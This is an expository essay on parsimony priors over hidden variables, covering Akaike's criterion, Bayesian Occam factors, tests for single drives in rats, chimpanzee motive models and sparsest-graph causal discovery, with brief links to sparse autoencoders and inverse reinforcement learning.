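# Parsimony priors over hidden variables in AI interpretation and goal inference

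## What it means to prefer fewer hidden variables

A parsimony prior is any rule, penalty or prior probability that favours explanations with fewer hidden variables, fewer links or shorter descriptions. The best-known version is Ockham's razor. Statisticians and biologists have long used such rules, and AI researchers use them when they try to work out what a neural network represents internally or what goal lies behind an agent's actions. In both cases, the researchers have a detailed record of what happened but cannot directly observe what produced it.

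In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, the psychologists Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) studied how people choose explanations, using a story about an antique museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. A misplaced spring-plug would cause both faults. So would worn gears, which slow the clock, together with a winding malfunction, which makes it skip. Earlier experiments on similar cases had mostly found that children and adults prefer the single cause. Nobody in the story opens the clock, so people have to choose based on how it behaves and what they already believe about clocks.

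The spring-plug, the gears and the winding fault are hidden variables, or latents, which are quantities that someone posits to explain observations but does not directly observe. A prior is a belief about how common each fault is, held before examining this clock. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions single it out, up to harmless relabelling or rescaling (it makes no difference which fault one calls A, or in what unit one measures wear). Running slow and skipping hours do not identify their cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives a simpler example in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*. With a single reading of a kettle's temperature and pressure, infinitely many straight lines pass through the point. A rule such as "take the flattest line" would pick one of them, but the choice would come from the rule rather than the data.

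A repairer can miscount faults in two ways. Merging is representing two or more distinct hidden variables as one, as when the gears and the winding are both faulty but the repairer records one fault. Splitting is representing one hidden variable as several, as when only the spring-plug is out of place but the repairer records two faults. Whether a parsimony prior risks only merging, or can also lead to splitting, depends on what it counts.

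### What a parsimony rule can count

At least five quantities are in use:

- latents in total, meaning every hidden variable in the explanation;
- latents active per input, meaning those the explanation needs for one observation;
- edges, the links between variables, such as causal arrows or connections inside a network;
- adjustable parameters, the numbers a model leaves open for the data to settle;
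- bits, the length of a message that states the model and then the data with its help.

Counting total latents and counting latents active per input can rank even very small models differently. Suppose every picture in a collection shows one shape in one colour, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. One model has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them per picture. Another has nine, one for each combination (red square, red circle and so on), and uses one per picture. The first model is simpler by total latents, and the second is simpler by latents active per input. The nine-latent model is also flawed in two ways, because it merges red with square in a single latent and splits red across three latents.

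A model with more causes can also have fewer parameters. Sober imagines a model in which many genes affect an organism's chance of surviving to adulthood, but only through the number of "plus" variants the organism carries. The chance of survival is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each variant, so a model with ten genes needs only two parameters. A model with one gene and a separate survival rate for each of its three genotypes needs three.

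Even "the number of causes" is ambiguous. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo distinguished the number of causes an explanation invokes from the number it leaves unexplained. Across four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. If worn gears made a clock's winding mechanism malfunction, an explanation of the clock's behavior that cites both would invoke two causes but leave only the worn gears unexplained.

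In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) sort most of these notions into two groups. A theory is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, and parsimonious by constraints if it can accommodate few distinct patterns of data. The two go together when each extra part can adjust to the data, as when a statistician adds a variable to a regression. When the parts are fixed, a theory can have many of them and still accommodate few patterns. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. Scientists have often used an argument for one kind of parsimony to defend the other, which seems to be the source of much confusion about Ockham's razor.

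### Why prefer the simpler explanation at all

Someone may believe that the world is simple, so that explanations with fewer parts are true more often. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed building this belief into the prior by giving simpler equations a higher probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, Jeffreys later proposed giving a law prior probability 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the order of its equation, the degree, and the absolute values of the coefficients. Karl Popper pointed out a flaw. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has coefficient zero, so "the law is a parabola" cannot be less probable than "the law is a straight line". One repair is to require parabolas to have a non-zero squared term, so that no equation belongs to both families.

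The belief that fewer hidden variables are more probable needs justification. Sober compares it to assuming that a basket nobody has looked into more probably holds no apples than one, and more probably one than two. That assumption needs evidence about baskets, either frequencies or a well-confirmed theory. Assumptions about hidden variables in minds and mechanisms need the same kind of evidence.

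Another reason to prefer fewer hidden variables is that a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the chance features of one sample and then predict the next sample badly. This is a good reason, though less general than statisticians once thought. Dubova and colleagues fit polynomials to points generated by a cubic equation, and show that the curves of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while those of degree 1 and degree 20 do worse. The usual explanation is that the fitting procedure steers very large models towards smooth solutions, so these models are still constrained, but not by a deliberate limit on the number of parameters.

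Simple models are also easier for people to understand and use. Doctors have used small decision trees to prioritise victims at the site of an accident. But having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to understand. A nonlinear model with one parameter can trace almost any curve, including the outline of an elephant, and people learn little from looking at that parameter. A model can also be easy to understand but wrong about the world. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of LEGO sets in which the relation between price and the minimum age on the box is positive, negative or absent, depending on which other variables the model includes, such as the number and weight of the pieces.

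Only the belief that the world is simple bears directly on truth. If that belief is correct, an explanation with fewer parts is more likely to be right. How easy an explanation is to understand depends on the reader. Predictive accuracy is closer to truth but still distinct from it, since a false model with few parameters can predict better than a true one whose many parameters a researcher must estimate from noisy data. Philosophers distinguish a reason to believe a theory from a reason to use it as a working tool. This distinction is important for anyone who wants to know how many goals an agent has, and not only what it will do next.

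### Akaike's criterion on a worked example

In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned the argument from prediction into a formula. Take a model M and set its adjustable parameters to the values that make the observed data most probable; call the result L(M). Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, that an unbiased estimate of how well M will predict new data from the same source is

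log Pr(data | L(M)) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Higher is better in this form. (Many textbooks multiply by −2, so that lower is better.) Each parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than one to earn its place.

Sober illustrates the models with invented figures on lung cancer, for four groups of 1,000 people. Among smokers exposed to asbestos there are 50 cases; among smokers without exposure, 30; among exposed non-smokers, 20; among people with neither, 3. The probability of cancer is b for the last group. Smoking adds s, asbestos adds a, and having both adds a further i on top of s and a. Each model fixes some of these at zero and leaves the others open. Sober does not work out the scores, but they follow if one treats each person as an independent draw and uses natural logarithms:

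| Model | Open parameters | k | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | b | 1 | −478.6 | −479.6 |
| Only asbestos | b, a | 2 | −471.6 | −473.6 |
| Only smoking | b, s | 2 | −461.5 | −463.5 |
| Two additive causes | b, s, a | 3 | −451.8 | −454.8 |
| Two interacting causes | b, s, a, i | 4 | −451.7 | −455.7 |

The interacting model fits the table perfectly, with b, s, a and i at 3, 27, 17 and 3 per thousand. The additive model expects between 48 and 49 cases among people with both exposures, where the table has 50. This misfit lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.1, and the additive model has one fewer parameter, so it scores slightly better on the criterion. Dropping asbestos as well would remove one more parameter but lower the log-likelihood by nearly ten, so the criterion keeps both causes. The number of causes doesn't distinguish the additive model from the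 interacting one, since both have two and they differ only in i.

The interacting model would have come out ahead if the doubly exposed group had 65 cases instead of 50. A win of about one point for the simpler model is weak evidence that smoking and asbestos do not interact, and Akaike's theorem concerns predictive accuracy rather than that question. A rival formula, the Bayesian Information Criterion, penalizes each parameter by half the logarithm of the sample size, about 4.1 for these 4,000 people, and picks the same model by a wider margin. Some philosophers, including Sober, see no conflict between such formulas, arguing that Akaike's estimates predictive accuracy while the Bayesian one estimates how probable it is that a model is true.

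Investigators can observe smoking and asbestos, but Sober argues that the method also works for causes nobody can observe, such as preferences, because the calculation only requires the parameter values that make the observed behaviour most probable. Those values must be unique. If two sets of values tie for the best fit, the model is not identifiable and Akaike's formula does not apply.

### How a Bayesian calculation penalises flexibility

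A Bayesian can arrive at a preference for the simpler model without first believing that the world is simple. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, starts from the probability that a model H assigns to the data D once one averages over all its parameter settings w, weighting each by its prior:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw.

The marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence, is the integral of a model's likelihood over the prior on its parameters. Because the probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to one, a model that could have produced many different data sets has less probability left for the one that occurred. For a single parameter, the integral is roughly the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is the width of the range that remains plausible after seeing the data divided by the width of the range allowed before.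 A parameter that was allowed a wide range but needs a precise value to fit the data therefore greatly reduces the marginal likelihood.

MacKay's worked example is a picture of a tree with part of a box showing on either side of the trunk. The two parts have the same height and colour, and the question is whether there is one box behind the tree or two. Suppose a box can have 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours. If there are two boxes, their heights have a 1 in 20 chance of matching, their colours have a 1 in 16 chance, and each of two edges has about a 1 in 2 chance of being hidden. Starting from equal prior odds, the odds in favour of one box are therefore 20 × 16 × 2 × 2, or roughly 1,000 to 1.

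The figure depends on the assumed ranges. Allowing 40 heights would double the odds, though the picture is the same. More importantly, the calculation treats the two boxes as independent. If boxes in this place usually came in matching pairs, the factors of 20 and 16 would drop out and the odds would fall to about 4 to 1. A large penalty on a second hidden cause therefore lacks support when hidden causes tend to resemble each other or occur together.

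### Leaving a cause out and ruling it out

When A is enough to explain an event, a parsimony rule can recommend either asserting A and making no claim about a further cause B, or asserting A and concluding that B is absent. Sober's 2026 article on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first a "razor of silence" and the second a "razor of denial". John Stuart Mill's view that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A suffices is a razor of silence.

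Silence is cheap to justify. "A" can never be less probable than "A and B", just as a basket can never be less likely to hold at least one apple than at least two. "A and not B" has no such guarantee, and the museum clock shows how far the two can diverge. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo assume that the three faults occur independently and always produce their effects, and compare the prior probabilities of the explanations:

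| How common each fault is | Form of explanation | One cause | Two causes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | silent about other faults | 20% | 4% | 5 : 1 |
| 20% of clocks | denies other faults | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4 : 1 |
| 80% of clocks | silent about other faults | 80% | 64% | 5 : 4 |
| 80% of clocks | denies other faults | 3.2% | 12.8% | 1 : 4 |

When faults are rare, it hardly matters whether an explanation leaves open the possibility of other faults or rules them out. When faults are common, the single cause is still the more probable explanation if the other faults are left open, but it becomes the less probable one, by four to one, if they are ruled out. Explanations that rule out other faults are unlikely to be true in that case anyway, because more than half of the clocks with both symptoms would have all three faults.

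People do not distinguish well between leaving a cause out of an explanation and saying that the cause is absent. In three studies with 982 participants in the United States, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo explicitly stated which causes were absent ("misplaced spring-plugs, but not worn gears or a winding malfunction"), and participants still preferred the single cause more than the probabilities justified. This preference weakened when the story made the absence of a fault necessary for the symptoms, or described absences as causes with their own effects. Researchers who read a sparse model of a network can make the same mistake if they conclude that a component missing from the model plays no part in the network, when they have only shown that the model could do without it.

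### Hidden variables in networks and agents

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations. Anyone who runs the network can read every activation exactly, but can't read off which properties of the input the activations represent, such as that a sentence is in French or mentions a date. These properties are hidden in the same sense as the clock's worn gears, so researchers have to posit them. They call them features and usually model each one as a direction in the space of activations.

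A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active latents. Each latent has a direction, and the set of directions is a dictionary. The recipe is older than its use on networks. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, whose own data were images, give the standard version: for each sample y, choose a dictionary D and coefficients a that keep

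½‖y − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

small when summed over all samples. The squared term charges for errors of reconstruction. The other term is L1, the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, and λ sets how much error a researcher will accept for a smaller sum. The more obvious thing to penalise is L0, the number of coefficients that are not zero, but minimising it is computationally intractable in general, and L1 is a tractable stand-in. In an SAE the coefficients are the latents' activations, and the small network computes them in one pass where older methods search for them afresh for each sample. Both penalties fall on the latents active per input. Researchers usually fix the total number in advance.

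In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from a record of what an agent did and where. The reward function is hidden, and so is the planner, the process that turns the agent's values into actions, with whatever biases the agent has. For example, a driver who takes the long way home may like the view or may have misjudged the route. Many methods assume a particular planner and look for a single reward function. If the driver was sometimes heading home and sometimes looking for fuel, such a method will merge the two reward functions behind the trips.

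## Testing for one drive or several in animals

Psychologists studying rats faced the problem of counting hidden motives. A rat deprived of water drinks more, works harder for water and tolerates a worse taste. Many psychologists explained all three changes by a drive, a lasting bodily condition that arouses and directs behaviour. *Drives*, by Young and Brown, lists hunger, thirst and the need for air as examples. A drive is an intervening variable, a hidden variable between observed causes and observed effects. According to Verplanck and Hayes in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, learning theorists tied drive to how long they deprived the animal and how its behaviour changed as a result. The theorists also relied, usually without saying so, on a way to reset the drive to zero, such as letting the animal eat and drink until it stopped.

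Neal Miller gave the textbook case in the 1950s. Three things make a rat thirsty: hours without water, dry food and an injection of salt solution. Three measures show how thirsty it is: how much water it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking. Linking every cause directly to every measure takes nine links, but only six are needed if every cause acts on thirst and thirst acts on every measure. The saving grows with the number of causes and measures, since ten of each need 100 direct links but only 20 through one drive.

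The ethologist Robert Hinde criticised such schemes in a 1959 article, *Unitary drives*. The single-drive model uses three fewer links than the nine-link model, but that is no evidence that rats have a single thirst drive. However, the single-drive model also has a testable implication that the nine-link model lacks.

### The determinant test

Suppose that treatment i raises the average drive by aᵢ, and that each unit of drive raises measure j by bⱼ. If the drive carries all of the influence, the effect of treatment i on measure j is the product Eᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ. For any two treatments and any two measures, it follows that

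E₁₁E₂₂ − E₁₂E₂₁ = a₁b₁a₂b₂ − a₁b₂a₂b₁ = 0.

The left-hand side is the determinant of a two-by-two piece of the table of effects. With one drive, every such determinant is zero. Take an invented example in which dry food, salt and a day without water raise thirst by 1, 2 and 3 units, and each unit of thirst adds 4 ml of drinking, 6 lever presses a minute and 2 units of quinine:

| Treatment | Extra water drunk (ml) | Extra lever presses per minute | Extra quinine tolerated (units) |
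|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Salt | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| A day without water | 12 | 18 | 6 |

The top left corner gives 4 × 12 − 6 × 8 = 0, and the other eight determinants are zero too. Now suppose a day without water weakens the rats, so they press only 10 extra times a minute instead of 18. The first and third rows then give 4 × 10 − 6 × 12 = −32. A day without water now has three times the effect of dry food on drinking but less than twice the effect on lever pressing, and no single set of strengths can produce both ratios.

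The altered table rules out a single drive but doesn't show what should replace it. One repair keeps the single drive and adds a direct link from deprivation to lever pressing, for seven links in all. Another adds a second drive, which needs 12 links if both drives connect to everything, more than the nine direct links that the single drive was meant to replace. The comparison changes if we count free parameters instead of links. One drive has five, because its six link strengths include an arbitrary choice of unit. Two drives have eight, still fewer than the nine entries in the table. But the table can't identify the two drives, because any two independent mixtures of them would produce the same effects. For example, hunger and thirst would fit the data as well as general need and a preference for liquids.

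Measured effects include sampling error, so the determinants are never exactly zero. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derive the same product rule for questionnaires and build a significance test on it. Their example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The answers correlate strongly, and researchers usually add them up as a measure of one underlying satisfaction. In an American survey of about 13,000 people, agreement with each of four statements was associated with a 15 to 28 per cent lower risk of dying in the next four years. The fifth statement, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had almost no association with mortality. If a single underlying satisfaction explained the answers and their whole association with mortality, a mismatch with the product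 rule this large would occur in about one in 90 billion samples.

A correlation between Miller's three measures from rat to rat would therefore not have been enough to show a single drive. The five answers on the scale correlate well enough to pass the usual checks for a single factor, but they don't stand in fixed proportions when one compares people who died with people who survived. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that a failed test leaves several explanations open. The answers may reflect several latent variables, or what each statement describes may have its own effect on health.

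### When effects are not proportional

The determinant test assumes that each extra unit of drive adds the same amount to a given measure. If drinking rises in proportion to thirst but lever pressing rises with the square of thirst, thirst levels of 1 and 2 produce 1 and 2 units of drinking and 1 and 4 units of pressing. The determinant is then 1 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 2, although there is only one drive.

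A weaker test still works if every measure keeps rising as thirst rises. Two treatments that make a rat drink the same amount must then have made it equally thirsty, so they must also match on the lever-pressing and quinine measures. An experimenter could adjust a dose of salt until rats drink as much as they do after twelve hours without water, then compare the other measures. More generally, all the measures must rank the treatments in the same order.

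This test has its own weak points. Rats that already press as fast as they can will press at the same rate even if some are thirstier. Group averages can also mislead. Suppose salt gives every rat a thirst of 2, while deprivation gives half of them a thirst of 4 and the other half none. If drinking is proportional to thirst and pressing to its square, both groups drink the same amount on average, but the deprived group presses twice as much.

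### Did the measures move together?

In 1951 Verplanck and Hayes put 12 rats through every combination of four ways of living for 21 hours and three kinds of meal. After a further half hour with neither food nor water, the rats had an hour with food, water or both. The average amounts, in grams, were:

| Available during the 21 hours | Water drunk, only water offered | Water drunk, both offered | Food eaten, only food offered | Food eaten, both offered |
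|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 3.20 | 4.77 | 2.52 | 3.60 |
| Water only | 1.08 | 7.26 | 7.02 | 8.68 |
| Food only | 14.00 | 15.85 | 1.11 | 5.55 |
| Neither | 4.18 | 10.05 | 6.03 | 8.97 |

The two measures of drinking rank the treatments differently. Rats deprived of food drank less than undeprived rats when only water was available, but more when food was available too. Both differences are statistically significant. Similarly, rats deprived of water ate less dry food than undeprived rats when they had nothing to drink, but more when they could drink. No single level of thirst or hunger at the start of the hour can explain these reversals.

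They don't require two kinds of thirst, though. A hungry rat eats a lot of dry food, which makes it thirsty within the hour. In a later experiment with 48 rats, those that spent an hour eating after a day without food drank 10.5 grams of water in the next hour, compared with 1.2 grams for those that had spent the hour with only water. Measuring how much the rats ate had therefore changed how thirsty they were. Verplanck and Hayes concluded that simple theories of drive, such as those based on Clark Hull's 1943 work, needed revision, and they preferred more experiments on deprivation to a list of new drives.

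Miller's own work with Bailey and Stevenson, which Verplanck and Hayes cite, is harder to reconcile with one drive. After damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, rats ate more food but showed weaker hunger in behaviour they had learned for food rewards. Ordinary food deprivation raises both measures. A defender of a single hunger could reply that the damage left the drive itself in place but changed the link between hunger and eating, perhaps by making it harder for the rat to stop. That may be right, but the defender would then have to give up the claim that every treatment acts only through the drive.

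Physiologists have since identified some of the cells involved in thirst. *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* describes mice in which researchers deleted one channel protein from thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure. The mice drank less in response to concentrated blood, but the neurons still responded normally to angiotensin II, a hormone that also causes thirst. Here two causes reach the same neurons by separate routes, much as in Miller's diagram. Yet *Anatomical Organization of the Rat Subfornical Organ* reports that the excitatory neurons there that respond to dehydration form two non-overlapping populations. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* concludes that probably no single population regulates drinking.

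Two populations of neurons can count as one drive in Miller's sense. If both influenced drinking, lever pressing and quinine tolerance in the same proportions, every determinant would still be zero. The test distinguishes pathways by their patterns of effect, regardless of how many groups of cells make up each pathway.

### One stimulus and two responses

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought psychologists could do without inner states. He argued that if the environment determines an inner state and the state determines behaviour, a psychologist can relate behaviour to the environment directly, and learning about the state will not change that relation. Elliott Sober agrees that when there is only one stimulus and one response, we cannot tell from their frequencies whether an intervening variable connects them.

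*Black box inference* (Sober, 1998) proposed a way to test models with intervening variables against models without them, and applied it to an experiment on conditioning and another on chimpanzees. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) explains the reasoning with simple diagrams. The test depends on observing two responses to one stimulus. If the stimulus causes each response separately, then among animals that received the stimulus, those that show one response should be no more likely than the rest to show the other. If both responses come from an inner state that only some of the animals enter, the two should tend to occur together.

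For example, suppose the stimulus puts half the animals into the state, and each response independently has a 90 per cent chance of occurring in that state and a 10 per cent chance outside it. Each response then occurs in half the animals, and both occur in 41 per cent. If the responses had separate causes but each still occurred in half the animals, both would occur in only 25 per cent. But if the stimulus put every animal into the state, the responses would be uncorrelated, and the test could not detect the state. Factors other than the proposed state, such as differences in alertness, can also produce a correlation.

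Sober's main application concerns mindreading, which means forming beliefs about what others see, know or want. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stealing food from a human competitor preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. A chimpanzee might have learned two separate rules, one about lines of sight and another about noise, or it might understand that the competitor could notice the theft by sight or sound. Sober proposes giving the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. Success at one task should predict success at the other if they understand noticing, but not if they rely on two separate rules.

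Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that a chimpanzee without any idea of minds could also connect the two tasks. It might group open sightlines and loud noises under "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, because both had led to lost food. Its choices would then correlate just as a mindreader's would. The objection seems right. A correlation is evidence for a shared intermediate state, but other evidence is needed to show what that state represents.

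### One belief or several

In his 2009 chapter comparing models of lung cancer, Sober takes a different approach to mindreading. Hare and colleagues had let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tended to go for food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but a transparent barrier had no such effect. It also preferred food that the dominant had not seen being hidden.

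One model gives the subordinate a single kind of belief about the dominant's mind. The subordinate takes the food with probability p if it believes the dominant has not seen it, and q if it believes the dominant has. The rival model uses only beliefs about physical circumstances: whether there is an opaque barrier, whether there is a transparent barrier, and whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden. Each of these three beliefs needs a pair of probabilities, so the rival has six parameters instead of two. By Akaike's criterion, it must raise the log-likelihood by more than four to score better. The model with the more sophisticated belief is therefore the simpler one, although animal psychologists customarily treat "lower" mental processes as the more parsimonious explanation. Sober gives no frequencies, so it is unknown which model would score better.

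The two-parameter belief model needs so few parameters because it makes a strong assumption, that the physical situation fully determines whether the belief is present or absent. It therefore predicts the same frequency of taking food in every situation that hides the food from the dominant. A drive of adjustable strength could fit any set of frequencies if taking the food were the only behaviour measured. Sober adopts the assumption to make the models identifiable and sees no obvious way to do without it. But the test with two responses fails under this assumption, because a belief that the situation fully determines leaves no extra correlation between behaviours. A researcher who wants to use both methods has to give up the assumption in at least one of them.

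### Selfish or mixed motives

Whether an animal has one motive or several also matters when its choices affect others. In experiments by Silk and colleagues (2005) and Jensen and colleagues (2006), chimpanzees could deliver food to another chimpanzee without giving up any of their own. They did so about as often as expected if they were indifferent to the other animal.

Sober treats this as a choice between models and illustrates it with invented figures. An actor gives food to both itself and another animal 49 per cent of the time, only to itself 46 per cent, only to the other 3 per cent, and to neither 2 per cent. The probability of an outcome depends only on whether the actor gets food in the selfish model, and only on whether the other animal does in the altruistic model. The two models of motivational pluralism include both concerns, but differ in whether the effect of one depends on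 the other.

Which model scores better depends on how many choices the researchers observe. If one treats the choices as independent and makes the four probabilities add up to one, replacing the selfish model with the additive pluralist one raises the log-likelihood by about 0.13 per 100 choices but adds one parameter. The selfish model therefore scores better with 100 choices, and the pluralist one scores better with 1,000, even if the chimpanzees choose in the same proportions. The changeover comes at about 780 choices.

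Jensen and colleagues based their conclusion on pooled data from all their chimpanzees, but noted that two of the six "showed some possible signs of altruism". These two were the only ones that begged from or harassed the recipients, so they may have been hoping for food in return. Their behavior still raises a puzzle for any method that accepts or rejects hypotheses, because a researcher could accept selfishness for the whole group using the pooled data, yet reject it for two members using the separate data.

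Suppose six chimpanzees each choose 100 times whether to feed both themselves and a partner or only themselves. Four of them feed both 44 times each, and the other two do so 62 times each. Together they feed both 300 times out of 600, which is the total expected if all six were indifferent. Giving one of the two more generous animals its own rate in the model, instead of 50 per cent, raises the log-likelihood by 2.9, which is enough to justify an extra parameter. Doing the same for one of the other four raises it by only 0.7, which is not enough.

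Sober replies that the pooled and separate models suit different prediction tasks. One task is to predict new pooled results from these six chimpanzees, or from six others drawn from the same population. The other is to predict what each of the six will do. Different models can be best for the two tasks without contradiction. In the illustration, a flat rate of 50 per cent fits the pooled total perfectly. For predicting the animals individually, six separate rates raise the log-likelihood by 8.7 over the flat rate. Subtracting one for each of the six parameters leaves the separate rates ahead by 2.7.

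The reply works for prediction, but the pooled model does not describe any individual chimpanzee. In the illustration, none of the six chooses at the pooled rate, and pooling hides a preference in two of them because the others lean slightly the other way. Finding out what a particular animal cares about requires separate data for that animal, just as inferring rewards may require separating the goals that one agent switches between.

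Pooling different tasks under the name "altruism" carries a similar risk. *With a Little Help from a Friend* describes experiments by Warneken and colleagues in which chimpanzees handed a stick to a person who was struggling to reach it, whether or not they got a reward. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) gave one group of chimpanzees an action that released food to a partner, and another group the same action, which now blocked the partner's food. Both groups performed it regardless of its effect on the partner. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports a preference for helping on a third task. These experiments used different animals and procedures, so the determinant test cannot be applied to their combined results. The test would require the same chimpanzees, several treatments that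 might change their concern for others, and measures of both kinds of helping.

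## When the causal graph with the fewest edges is the true one

Although having fewer links was no evidence for Miller's thirst drive, statisticians and philosophers working on causal inference have worked out when the explanation with the fewest links is correct. They draw a causal graph with a node for each variable and an arrow, or edge, from each direct cause to its effect. The basic theory assumes that the graph has no loops and includes every common cause of its variables.

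The Markov condition connects the graph to the data by requiring each variable to be independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects, once we know the values of its direct causes. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are dependent, but become independent given Z. In X → Z ← Y, where the two arrows meet at a "collider", X and Y are independent, but become dependent given Z. For example, if either of two faults can stop a clock, and we know that the clock has stopped, ruling out one fault makes the other more likely.

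Leaving out an edge always implies some independence, so an edge must join any two variables that stay dependent whatever else we hold fixed. But an independence in the data doesn't require removing an edge, because a graph that joins every pair satisfies the Markov condition for any data. Researchers need a further assumption to choose a graph with fewer edges.

Even then, independences often don't determine the direction of every arrow. The chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y imply the same independences, so they are "Markov equivalent". Below, finding the true graph means finding it up to this equivalence.

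### Four razors

Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, compares eleven assumptions that narrow down the candidate graphs. Four of them, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Razor | What it assumes about the true graph |
|---|---|
| Causal minimality | Removing any edge would violate the Markov condition |
| Frugality | No graph that satisfies the Markov condition has fewer edges |
| Unique frugality | The graph is frugal, and every graph with equally few edges is equivalent to it |
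| Faithfulness assumption | The graph satisfies the Markov condition, and every independence in the data follows from it |

Suppose that X and Y are independent, with no other independences among X, Y and Z. Of the 25 possible graphs without loops, seven satisfy the Markov condition: the collider X → Z ← Y and the six graphs with all three edges. Causal minimality rules out only the two that add an unnecessary edge between X and Y to the collider. It keeps the other four three-edge graphs because removing any one of their edges would imply an independence that the data lack. Frugality keeps only the collider, which has the fewest edges of the seven.

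The faithfulness assumption implies unique frugality. If a graph is faithful, each of its edges joins two variables that stay dependent whichever other variables we condition on. Every other graph that satisfies the Markov condition must also join those pairs, so none can have fewer edges.

### The sparsest permutation algorithm

Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, turned frugality into a search procedure:

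1. List every possible ordering of the variables.
2. For each ordering, build a graph. Draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one.
3. Count the edges in each graph, and return the graph or graphs with the fewest.

In the example above, the two orderings that put Z last give the collider, with two edges. The other four orderings give three edges.

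Raskutti and Uhler proved that, given the correct list of independences, the algorithm finds the true graph exactly when unique frugality holds. This nearly restates the assumption, since the algorithm looks for the graph with the fewest edges. Their more informative result is that unique frugality is strictly weaker than faithfulness, so the algorithm can succeed even when some independences are accidental.

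Their example has four variables and the edges 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4 and 1 → 4. The edge strengths happen to make variables 1 and 2 independent given 4. Algorithms that delete an edge whenever they find an independence would delete 1 → 2, which is a real effect. The sparsest permutation algorithm keeps it, because every graph without it needs at least five edges. For instance, the ordering 1, 4, 2, 3 removes that edge but adds two others.

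Sometimes several graphs tie for the fewest edges. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (Hourican and Quax, 2026) discusses two fair coins, X and Y, and a third variable, Z, that records whether they differ, with occasional errors. Every pair of variables is independent, but any two together predict the third. Three colliders fit equally well, each with two edges and a different variable in the middle. If we know that the coins were tossed before the record was made, only the graph with Z in the middle remains.

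The algorithm is also slow because it searches every ordering of the variables, and nine variables have 362,880 orderings. *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (Lam, Andrews and Ramsey, 2022) puts its practical limit at about nine variables. The paper's faster version searches only some of the orderings and handles 100 variables accurately in simulations.

A graph with fewer edges can also have more parameters. This doesn't happen in linear models with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, where each edge has one coefficient. But if four yes-or-no causes point at one yes-or-no effect, the effect needs a separate probability for each of the 16 combinations of causes. Each cause also needs one parameter, so this graph has four edges and 20 parameters. Another graph on five such variables can have five edges and only 11 parameters, if no variable has more than two direct causes.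 Lam shows that counting edges and counting parameters can favour different graphs for the same data.

### When two effects cancel

Contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of stroke. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Lam uses this example to show how a direct and an indirect effect can nearly cancel. In a linear version with exact cancellation, X affects Z, and both affect Y:

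Z = aX + N₁

Y = bZ − abX + N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are noise terms, independent of X and of each other, and neither a nor b is zero. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = b(aX + N₁) − abX + N₂ = bN₁ + N₂.

Suppose the true graph has three edges, X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y, and X's direct effect on Y exactly cancels its effect through Z. X and Y are then independent. The sparsest graph that satisfies the Markov condition has only two edges, X → Z and Y → Z, so it omits the effect of X on Y and reverses the effect of Z on Y.

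With Gaussian noise, both graphs can produce exactly the same data, so a larger sample would not help. The distribution is also perfectly faithful to the wrong graph, so checking faithfulness would not reveal the mistake. An experiment can. If a = b = 1 and X and the noise terms all have variance one, the two graphs make these predictions:

| Intervention | True graph | Two-edge graph |
|---|---|---|
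| Raise X by 1 | Z rises by 1, Y stays the same | Z rises by 1, Y stays the same |
| Raise Z by 1 | Y rises by 1 | Y stays the same |
| Raise Y by 1 | Z stays the same | Z rises by 0.5 |
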